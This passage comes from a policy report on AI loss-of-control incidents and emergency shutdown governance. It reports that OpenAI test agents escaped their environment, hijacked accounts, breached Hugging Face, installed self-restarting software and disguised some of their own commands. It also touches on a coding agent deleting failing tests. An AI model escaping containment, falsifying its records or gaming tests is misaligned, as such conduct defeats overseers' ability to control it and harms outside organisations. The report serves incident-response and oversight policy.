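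This pause caused much less disruption than the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5. The main model was an internal research prototype, so no hospital or bank depended on it. The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but OpenAI says the commercial version has safeguards that the company had removed or reduced for the tests. Customers kept their service throughout, so the incident offers no evidence about how well a fallback model or a list of essential customers would work.

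OpenAI says it will restart models one workload at a time, in restricted environments with controls on network access, prompts, monitoring and review. Even lower-risk hacking tests will not resume automatically. These conditions specify which safeguards must be in place, but not what evidence would show that they work. That evidence matters because when OpenAI restarted on 7 July, it had fixed the flaws it knew about, but the agents used another one within about a day. A better condition would have been that a separate team had tried and failed to break out of the repaired environment.

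Some of the measures existed before July. OpenAI had an AI safety incident response plan, teams that tested its defences, and software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. But the monitoring had focused mainly on coding agents that staff used, so it gave little protection in research tests. OpenAI says many of its newer training methods were also in development well before the attack.

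After the attack, OpenAI expanded the monitoring to cover training and tests of its leading models, and set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is the most useful of the new measures, because staff no longer need to be sure a test is dangerous before pausing it. Three of OpenAI's alerts (27 June, 5 July and 19 July) fell on a weekend, which is another reason for a rule that doesn't depend on finding a senior manager.

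OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate knowing what to look for. Also, the responders on 27 June understood fairly well what the agents were doing and still let the test run. When the report came out, OpenAI was still working on an automatic stop for cases where nobody answers a page, a severity scale for escalating alerts, and rules on who may pause a system, notify others or approve a restart.

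METR's investigation cannot establish whether these changes are enough. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises, starting on 29 July, and returned twice because their first sets of data left gaps. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the basic terms of the work. They say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge knowing that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their edits, but they stand by their findings.

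In about 7 per cent of the evaluated transcripts, agents had made some of their commands look like different ones. The alterations were small, but responders to a similar incident cannot assume that an agent's own record is accurate. They need to save copies of the logs somewhere the agents cannot reach before shutting anything down.

### RAND's three gaps

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research institute RAND a year before the attack, defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The attack on Hugging Face fits the first part of that definition, although the damage was limited. According to Hugging Face, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack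 on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the hacking tests.

The incident most clearly confirms Somani and colleagues' finding that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They urged developers to write escalation protocols and practise them. Eleven months later, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents were communicating through an improvised channel and moving across the network, but had to judge for themselves whether that was serious enough to stop a test. OpenAI has promised to define which behaviours require escalation, which suggests that it sees the same gap.

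The evidence on detection is mixed. Somani and colleagues worried that nobody agreed on the warning signs of a loss of control, and that developers did most of the monitoring with little outside checking. Both companies' tools raised alarms in time, so more monitoring tools might not have helped much. The people who received the alarms did not connect them or recognise how serious they were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed or failed to act on the earlier signals.

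In September, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the site from 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that other researchers agreed this looked like an attempt to find a way in, though they saw no evidence that it succeeded. Wiedermann-Moeller argued that catching this activity in May could have prevented the July attack. He may be right, but he had the advantage of already knowing whose agents to look for.

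Somani and colleagues thought ordinary cybersecurity was essential to containment but might not be enough. In this incident it failed to contain the agents, because they found flaws that nobody knew about. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. But ordinary measures were enough to end the attack. Hugging Face cut off network access and rebuilt its machines, and OpenAI stopped the tests in which the models were running.

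Somani and colleagues' most serious containment worry is an AI system that gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. The incident tested this only slightly. The agents installed self-restarting software on eleven Hugging Face machines, but the models controlling it were running in OpenAI's tests, so OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening. An open-weight model running on computers in several countries would have been much harder to stop. The incident also didn't test how governments would coordinate, or how essential services would cope with losing an AI system they relied on.

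### What to tell the public in the first 72 hours

During an emergency, a company has a strong incentive to give a reassuring account, and it holds most of the evidence, so it makes sense to decide beforehand what it will tell the public within the first three days. A first notice could state what has happened, whether the company has stopped the system involved, who may be affected and what they should do, who is investigating, and when the next update will come. It should also list what the company does not yet know.

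Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July, about three days after the last recorded action in the intrusion. It told users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, said it was still checking whether the attack had affected customer data, and did not guess at the source. Explanations of motive are better left for later. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test and might not have considered this cheating, but Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked, and that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

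Companies can have good reason to keep some information secret for a while. Others may run the same server software, so publishing the details of a previously unknown flaw before JFrog had a fix ready could have helped attackers. The same applies to exposed passwords and to any technique that outsiders could copy. But a company should have to name the specific risk that justifies the secrecy, and publish once that risk has passed. By this test, OpenAI could have withheld the details of the flaw on 6 July, but it would have struggled to justify withholding that its agents had taken over a server, because disclosing this would have been embarrassing but would not have helped anyone repeat the attack.

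Early statements will need correcting, and the correction should be as visible as the original. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that both companies revised their accounts and argues that this is not a failure as long as each change is dated and explained. An accurate correction can still leave out something important. OpenAI said that Astra, its next model, was not involved. Its August report adds that a different model from the same family took part in the separate activity inside OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

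Information about related incidents has also come out piecemeal over many weeks. Outside researchers have linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a site for sharing software, and OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after others had reported them, according to The Straits Times. In tests run by the evaluator Irregular, several developers' models also reached real organisations. OpenAI described the incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face attack, Dubach reports. The incidents may well have had different causes, but a single record of them all would help people judge how often AI systems escape from tests. METR has suggested starting with narrower investigations that give the public basic facts sooner and following with fuller ones, according to The Decoder.

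Naming the attacker needs the most care. Schneier thinks the incident would have become an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Nobody publicly identified the source for five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and a confident wrong guess could have done more harm than the attack itself. If the evidence points to a foreign company, officials should first be able to ask that company or its government privately whether one of its tests has gone wrong. They would need to set up a channel for this before an incident, with a time limit so that private questions don't become a way to keep the public uninformed.

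## What compute providers can cut off and what they can supply

OpenAI could stop its agents in July because it controlled the tests they ran in. A compute provider may have to act on a model it neither trained nor operates, and how much it can do depends on what it sells.

### What a provider can see and stop

Some cloud companies resell a developer's model through their own service, as AWS does with Claude. Requests pass through the cloud company's systems, so the company knows which account sent each one and which model answered. It can run automatic filters over the text, though its contracts usually restrict what its staff may read. It can also block one customer or withdraw one model and leave the rest running, as AWS did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

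Other cloud customers rent machines and install their own model, which is called infrastructure as a service. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* notes that ordinary billing already lets the provider monitor and control how much computing power each customer uses. The provider can also restrict or shut off a rented machine at any stage, which a chip seller cannot do. But it usually doesn't know which model is running or what anyone is asking it, and the billing data look much the same whether the customer is summarising patient records or writing attack code.

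A data-centre owner that rents space, electricity and cooling to companies that bring their own servers may know even less. It sees little beyond power use, network traffic volume and who enters the building.

The table gives the usual position. Individual contracts differ, and a court or regulator may be able to order more than a contract allows.

| Provider | What it can observe | What its contract usually lets it stop | Precision |
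|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company reselling a model | Accounts, number of requests, model used, sometimes the text | A customer that breaks the rules of use; a model the developer withdraws | One account or one model |
| Cloud company renting out machines | Who pays, chips and hours used, data moved | A customer whose use is illegal or threatens security | One machine or one account, with everything on it |
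| Data-centre owner | Power, traffic, physical access | A tenant that doesn't pay or endangers the building | A rack or a hall, with all the tenant's own customers |

In the payment network case from the first section, a cloud company reselling the model could block the intruders and leave the hospitals connected. If the intruders had broken into a hospital's rented machine and were using the model there, the company renting it out could stop them only by cutting off the hospital's machine too.

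A company that sees more can still miss an attack. Anthropic tested its automatic monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only 8 every time. A company that sees only chip-hours has much less to go on, so it will probably learn of most incidents from somebody else.

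A compute provider can still act on what it is told. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes legally requiring providers to secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce the rules, which could mean restricting computing power for a customer or workload that breaks them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that the US government make sure providers check who their customers are, as banks do. The scheme is aimed at companies developing the most capable models, so it might well miss an intruder with a small account. In an emergency, its main benefit could be that the provider would already know whom to phone.

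### The NCSC's advice on pulling the plug

On 20 August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents, following several incidents in which AI systems had acted without authorisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice, which is mainly for organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents. An organisation that follows the advice will have a system that a compute provider can switch off in parts, though the advice doesn't oblige providers to do anything.

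The NCSC wants organisations to always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent. It recommends separating, where possible, the machine the agent acts on, the supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model. Suppose an agent on a hospital's server sends each new problem to a model in a cloud company's data centre. The cloud company can refuse the next request, which leaves the agent without further instructions. The server stays on, so investigators keep their evidence, and the model's other users are unaffected. If the agent and the model share one machine, stopping either may take down everything else on it.

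Credentials matter for the same reason. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* explains that the NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity, only the permissions it needs, and passwords or keys that expire quickly. The hospital can then revoke one agent's key without locking out the night-shift staff, and a stolen key soon expires even if nobody reacts.

Networks should also refuse any connection that the organisation has not approved. The NCSC ranks network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to a locally run model with no outside connection. The strictest level makes an escape harder, but it also removes the outside provider from the emergency plan, because only the hospital can stop a model that it runs on its own disconnected machine.

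As Turner reports, the NCSC also encourages organisations to make their agents' traffic easy to trace, for example by using internet addresses that lead back to the operator. This might not have helped Hugging Face in July, because the agents that attacked it used other people's credentials, but it might save days in finding the operator of an agent that is merely malfunctioning.

Some companies already sell such controls. MuleSoft, owned by Salesforce, has a product called Agent Kill Switch that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole account, according to Axios. Customers can therefore scale their response to the incident without waiting for the compute provider.

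### Plans that give providers a shutdown duty

Two proposals would go further and make compute providers part of a compulsory shutdown system. Neither is in force anywhere.

*A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, is a plan to prevent human extinction from AI that begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers and build in ways to shut models down. In an emergency, the authorities could then call on the provider, the developer or both, which would help if one of them didn't respond. But the plan relies on an international treaty, national licensing and regulators with the power to close whole projects, so a provider could hardly adopt its emergency procedures without these in place.

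*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes the second proposal, a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop companies from using more than a set amount of computing to train a model. The paper mentions 10<sup>25</sup> calculations as one possible starting limit, which a panel of experts would revise as training became more efficient. Governments would track advanced chips from the factory to the user, license their use and require checks on buyers. The hardware might shut down a large cluster that exceeded the limit, automatically or on a remote command.

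The limit would not reveal an incident involving an existing model. As a rule of thumb, a model does two calculations per parameter for each token (a fragment of a word) it processes. A model with 100 billion parameters that processed a million tokens for the intruders would do about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> calculations, one 50-millionth of the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues intend this because they want to intervene before anyone trains a dangerous system. They also accept that some of their mechanisms, particularly those that need modified hardware, are not ready.

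Parts of the scheme would still help in an incident. A register of large clusters would show officials where a model could be running, and a remote shutdown command, if it worked, would stop a hijacked cluster as well as an illegal training run. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* similarly argues for building the means for a coordinated halt before governments decide whether to use them. However, the shutdown command would also attract anyone who wanted to shut down the hospitals' AI.

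### Why a provider might not act, or act badly

A provider that cuts off a paying customer loses revenue at once and may face a claim for damages, while most of the harm from doing nothing may fall on third parties. One reader made this point in a comment on the announcement of *A Narrow Path*, and suggested giving the regulator, rather than the provider, the power to cut customers off and letting companies sue if it used that power needlessly.

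That would remove the commercial reason to delay, but the evidence would still be hard to judge. The June suspension suggests that officials can also act too quickly, and a regulator that expects to pay damages may become as hesitant as the company it replaced. It seems better to make the provider's decision easier. A contract could name the people whose requests the provider will act on, set a time limit for acting, and protect the provider from claims if it acts in good faith. The June withdrawal was fairly simple because Anthropic itself asked AWS to revoke access. A provider that suspects its own customer, without such a request, is in a harder position. It could start by temporarily limiting the customer's use while it makes enquiries.

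Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and also sell their own AI models, so they may gain when another company's model goes offline. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break customers' applications and send them to competitors, and that careful companies may therefore fall behind careless ones. But a provider may also own part of the developer it is supposed to restrain. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so it had money at stake on both sides in June. A provider should probably have to show its evidence to an independent body before imposing more than a brief restriction, unless serious harm is likely within the hour. In either case, it should have to publish its reasons later.

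Collateral damage depends mostly on how precisely the provider can act. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* argues that the power supply and the data-centre building give authorities another way to interrupt AI systems, and that regulators may not know where the largest models are running. Knowing their locations would be useful well before anyone cut the electricity. Cutting power to a data hall would stop a hospital's work there along with the intruders', so someone has to know in advance what else is running in the hall.

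The last objection is that a customer cut off by one provider can move to another. This is less of a problem for large workloads. A system that needs thousands of advanced chips cannot easily find them elsewhere at short notice, but an intruder with an open-weight model and a stolen credit card may have it running again within minutes. Providers could agree to warn one another. Each warning would have to include some evidence and expire after a few days, or a mistaken one could keep an innocent company off every major cloud. Such an agreement would not help against a model running on private or hidden hardware, and the article on energy levers acknowledges that its own measures are weakest there too.

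### Fallback models and reserved capacity

A provider can reduce the harm of a shutdown by supplying a replacement for what it cuts off. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in an October 2026 speech that the government plans to develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents and to support the people affected, as reported in Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment* (2026). For now, most support is commercial.

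Some fallback models already exist. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, AWS customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8. A legal duty to provide one has only been proposed. *Idea: Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* suggests that regulators require companies to have a safer, weaker model ready, so that society can temporarily do without the dangerous one. It compares this to requiring hospitals to have a backup power supply. The comparison works well for the duty to prepare, but a generator supplies the same electricity as the grid, while an older model may give a different answer. The post largely leaves open what a service should fall back to.

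The choice depends on what has gone wrong. If only the newest model is dangerous, an older model from the same developer is a good choice because it will usually require the fewest changes to the hospital's software. If someone has broken into the developer's systems, or a government has ordered the developer to stop serving the hospital, the older model will be unavailable too. A model from another developer on another cloud would protect the hospital in both cases, but the hospital would have to test and maintain two systems. Hospitals outside the United States have a further reason to consider this. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that contracts and company structure can reduce a foreign customer's exposure to an American cut-off but cannot remove it while the cloud or the AI system is American-owned.

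Cloud companies already sell reserved capacity that could run a fallback model, and customers pay for it whether or not they use it. They also sell capacity at a discount if they can take it back at short notice. A provider could combine the two by renting a hospital's reserved capacity to other customers for work that can wait, such as training a model, and reclaiming it in an emergency.

No public reserve of this kind appears to exist for hospitals or other essential services. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a "compute reserve" with a different purpose. One or more governments would buy advanced chips, then resell them or lease out their use at a rate meant to control the speed of AI progress, perhaps after reviewing the risks every six months. The reserve would not affect access to existing computing power. It would probably raise the price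 of computing by increasing demand for chips, and a large continuity reserve could do the same.

### Early access for defenders

A company under attack may need a model that is more capable than those on general sale, or one with fewer safeguards. Hugging Face had this problem in July, when hosted models refused to analyse its attack logs. Two programmes partly address this by approving defenders in advance.

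Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that defenders could find and fix software flaws before attackers had a comparable model. It promised participants up to $100 million in credits for Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, and pledged $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The first partners included AWS, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By June the programme had grown to about 200 firms.

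OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. The generally available version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. When OpenAI launched the model in September 2026, it said it would use Daybreak to widen access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards.

Both programmes are more useful before an attack than during one. A defender approved in advance does not have to prove its identity once an attack begins, but approval alone does not reserve any machines, and credits for using a model are of little use if the service is full. Small hospitals are unlikely to qualify for a programme built around companies that maintain critical software, so they would have to benefit indirectly, from the repairs those companies make. Approved access can also end without warning, as Glasswing's partners found in June.

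### A hospital service with too little capacity

Suppose a company runs an AI service for a group of hospitals that handles 10,000 requests an hour. If the developer withdraws the model and the fallback model can handle only 6,000, the other 4,000 will go unanswered every hour unless someone has decided what to do with them.

Without priorities, the service would answer requests as they came in, and 40 per cent of each type would go unanswered. The table shows the effect of a simple ranking. The figures are invented and assume constant demand for simplicity.

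| Type of request | Requests an hour | Answered without priorities | Answered with priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription checks and emergency admissions | 2,500 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Patient summaries needed the same day | 3,000 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| Letters and billing codes | 4,500 | 2,700 | 500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

Without the ranking, 1,000 urgent requests an hour go unanswered while the service writes 2,700 letters and billing codes. The hospitals therefore have to label each request before the emergency, and the company has to build a queue that uses the labels. Someone should also check the labels afterwards, because every department will be tempted to call its own work urgent.

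The letters still have to be written, and after six hours the backlog is 24,000 requests. If the normal service returns with capacity for 12,000 requests an hour, it can handle the 10,000 new ones and clear 2,000 from the backlog each hour, so it needs another twelve hours to catch up. If it returns with capacity for only 10,000, it won't catch up until demand falls.

Quality is harder to agree on, because the fallback model will make different mistakes. Suppose 50 of the 2,500 urgent requests each hour contain a dangerous error, such as a wrong dose. If the usual model catches 48 and the fallback catches 43, the number missed rises from two an hour to seven. The hospitals can measure this beforehand by running both models on old prescriptions whose errors they know. They might then decide to have pharmacists check every prescription for a high-risk drug by hand during a fallback, and would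 need to keep those pharmacists on call.

For other work, it can be sensible to lower quality to gain capacity. If shorter summaries and letters took half the computing power, the urgent requests would still use 2,500 units of capacity, but the 3,000 summaries would need only 1,500. The remaining 2,000 units would be enough for 4,000 letters and billing codes, so the service could answer 9,500 requests an hour instead of 6,000. Doctors would have to agree in advance which details a short summary can safely leave out.

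The price depends on how quickly the hospitals need the machines. At 2 cents a request, keeping capacity for 6,000 requests an hour idle all year would cost about $1.05 million, and capacity for all 10,000 would cost about $1.75 million. If the provider can rent the machines to others and reclaim them within 15 minutes, it might accept a standby fee of 15 per cent, or roughly $158,000 a year for the smaller reserve, plus the normal price of each request during an emergency. Hospital staff would have to handle about 625 urgent requests themselves during those 15 minutes. The contract should fix the emergency price in advance, because a hospital with no working alternative would have little power to bargain. It should also specify whether the developer pays if the withdrawal was its fault.

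The hospitals also need to know whether the 6,000 requests an hour are reserved for them alone. A provider could promise the same amount to ten hospital groups but keep a shared pool of only 12,000, assuming they will rarely need it at the same time. That is reasonable if each group's software fails at a different time, but if they all use the model that has just been withdrawn, they will all need the pool that evening. Each will then get 1,200 requests an hour, enough for less than half of its urgent work.

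## The AI Kill Switch Act and California's proposal for emergency halts

Hospitals and their suppliers can arrange fallback capacity by contract, but they cannot give a government the power to order a halt. In June 2026, US officials had to stretch export law to stop two models. Two proposals from later that year, neither of which is law, would create a specific power to order halts, one for the federal government and one for California.

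The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Anadolu Agency, companies would build the controls and use them when ordered to, and the government would not have a switch of its own.

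### Which companies the federal bill covers

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The bill applies to a company that operates such a system, or a product that contains one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

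A cloud company that resells a developer's model could meet this definition, while one that only rents out machines probably would not. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, a model released in June would have no revenue from the year before, so the bill would not cover it until the following January at the earliest. The model would be exempt during the months when people know least about what it can do. The department could correct this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

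### What companies would have to be able to do

Also within 90 days, the department would have to issue rules through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The rules would require each company to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

The bill also lists milder measures, such as slowing the model's output, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The list is close to one that O'Brien and colleagues drew up in 2023, and the bill borrows their term "deployment corrections". But the Secretary only has to consider requiring these measures. The bill will establish the graduated framework described in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)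 only if the department puts one in its rules. The Secretary must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but the bill doesn't require anyone to arrange a substitute service for the hospitals.

The bill also doesn't explicitly require companies to test their controls before an emergency. The department would publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, but they are not due until 180 days after enactment, three months after the compulsory rules.

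### What would justify an order

The Secretary could issue an order after determining that one of four kinds of incident has occurred:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from whatever monitors it or can shut it down.
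- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing its own safety restrictions, and gaining access to its own parameters without permission.

These triggers set very different thresholds. Much of the emergency may be over by the time officials have confirmed ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The other three triggers require no harm. For example, a coding agent that deletes a failing test so that its program appears to work is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and only the requirement that orders be proportionate would stop the government from shutting it down.

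The incident must also have happened already, so a credible warning is not enough. In the payment network case from the first section, the intruders are directing the model and have not yet done much damage by Friday evening. The department might have no power to act until losses reached $100 million, unless it could argue that the intruders' goal counted as one the developer had not intended. The bill would probably not have covered the jailbreak reported in June either, although Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to that case.

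None of the triggers applies to "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The exclusion may be narrower than it looks, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a test is no longer controlled once its agents are inside another company's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and officials should not have to decide during an attack whether the exclusion applies. Congress could exclude only conduct that stays within the test environment, and extend the bill to models still under development.

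### From the order to the appeal

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would then preserve the model's parameters and operating records, warn affected users where it can, and confirm that it has complied, all as soon as practicable. The department would check compliance through an audit, operating data, a site inspection or another forensic review. It would also have to report to Congress on the incident and the order, though the bill sets no deadline.

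A company that disagrees with the order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't decide within five days, the request counts as refused. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order.

Fines run up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine is over 14 times what the smallest covered company earns from its system each day. But a company that earns $20 billion a year from a system would lose about $55 million each day it was off, so paying the fine would be cheaper than obeying. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

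The bill does not specify how an order ends. The Secretary could presumably withdraw it, but the bill sets no expiry date for the order and no standard for restarting the system. A company that repairs its model in the third month would have missed both deadlines for a challenge, and the bill gives it no other procedure for getting the order lifted. The bill also provides no compensation for customers, or for a company whose system turns out to have been safe.

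### The bill's prospects

At the end of November, the bill (H.R. 9917) was with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

They might do better next year. Democrats won both chambers in November, and their House members have elected Lieu caucus chair, the party's fourth-ranking post there. However, President Trump favours industry self-regulation and could veto the bill. The Democratic majorities will be at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan support for mandatory kill switches but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects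 For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican who sponsors a separate bill called the AI Emergency Button Act, wants every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), the developer would decide when to use it. Kennedy tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. A single objection blocks that procedure, so the Senate has not voted on the merits. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September.

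In the payment network case, Kennedy's bill would help ensure that the developer could stop the model, but nobody outside the company could force the developer to stop it. The bill would still have some value, because when OpenAI wanted to stop one of its models in July, it needed nine days to find every version.

### California's plan

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a prompt full shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it could give the public "a false sense of security", according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. He changed course after AI agents escaped from tests and attacked outside companies. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that on 18 September 2026 he told two state agencies to recommend,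 among other things, how to require a kill switch.

The report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* is dated 16 November. According to UA.News, which summarised Anadolu's account of the report, the order would take effect immediately and stay in force during court review unless the court suspended it. CalMatters later reported that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain its own system. The table compares the plan with the federal bill.

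| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials, when the company refuses to act |
| Trigger | A listed incident that has already occurred | An imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control |
| Evidence | The Secretary's determination | "Compelling evidence" |
| Measure | Proportionate to the incident | The least restrictive that removes the threat |
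| Challenge | Petition to the Secretary; appeals court | Court review, with a possible temporary injunction |
| End | No provision | Officials rescind the order once the imminent danger has passed |
| Afterwards | Compliance check and a report to Congress | Investigation by the Office of Emergency Services, then updated guidance |

California's version is better suited to an emergency, because officials could act before the harm occurs and would have to lift the order when the danger passes. But the requirement for compelling evidence could keep them from acting early in an incident, when they may have only one alarming report that nobody has checked. A law that required only credible evidence would let them act sooner, but they would be wrong more often.

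Legislators would also have to define what counts as a refusal. In June, US officials took Anthropic's request for more time as a sign that it would not cooperate. A statute could give a company a fixed period to respond, perhaps an hour, and require officials to share their evidence at the start of it.

Some of that evidence could come from auditors. The report recommends that the state license independent organisations to test models throughout development and use, and that these organisations give regulators their unredacted findings. Auditors may hesitate to alarm a company that pays them. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories. The report therefore suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies.

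All of this needs legislation, since California has no such shutdown power today. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January.

Congress could still limit what California does. The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would bar states from placing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That would affect California's plans for auditors and faster reports, but it is less clear that it would affect the shutdown power. One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would let states keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast.

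### How officials would hear about an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident, but an emergency power is of little use to officials who learn of the emergency two weeks later. Unless the company reports it sooner, the Secretary would have to learn of it from victims, the press or the intelligence services.

SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most advanced models, already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. The public can submit reports too, as the Governor of California (2025) announced on signing the law. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties against a company that doesn't comply. Large developers must also send the office regular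 summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

The law's main weakness is how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it. CalMatters reports that the duty covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", a category that starts at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An AI that escaped from a test without injuring anyone would fall below that threshold. The November report recommends covering more kinds of incident and cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The definition probably matters more than the deadline, because the deadline applies only to incidents the law covers.

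*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a different definition of an incident. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk. One claim might be that the model cannot help someone with technical skills but no security training to find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a federal agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident, and the agency would coordinate emergency containment if needed. Afterwards the agency could investigate the model and require all relevant developers to improve their security. Ortega models these stages on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological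 research.

A jailbreak like the one Amazon found in June might have been reportable under this definition before anyone had misused it. But the developer writes the case, and a company that makes few or vague claims will have few incidents to report, so an independent reviewer would need to check the case before the model's release. Ortega's proposal also focuses on models already in public use, which leaves the same gap for internal tests as the federal bill.

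| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who hears | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to law enforcement for an imminent threat |
| California's November report | Recommendation | Government agencies | 48 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Homeland Security | 15 days |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, also by Moran | Bill | Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to tell Congress of the gravest cases | 7 days |
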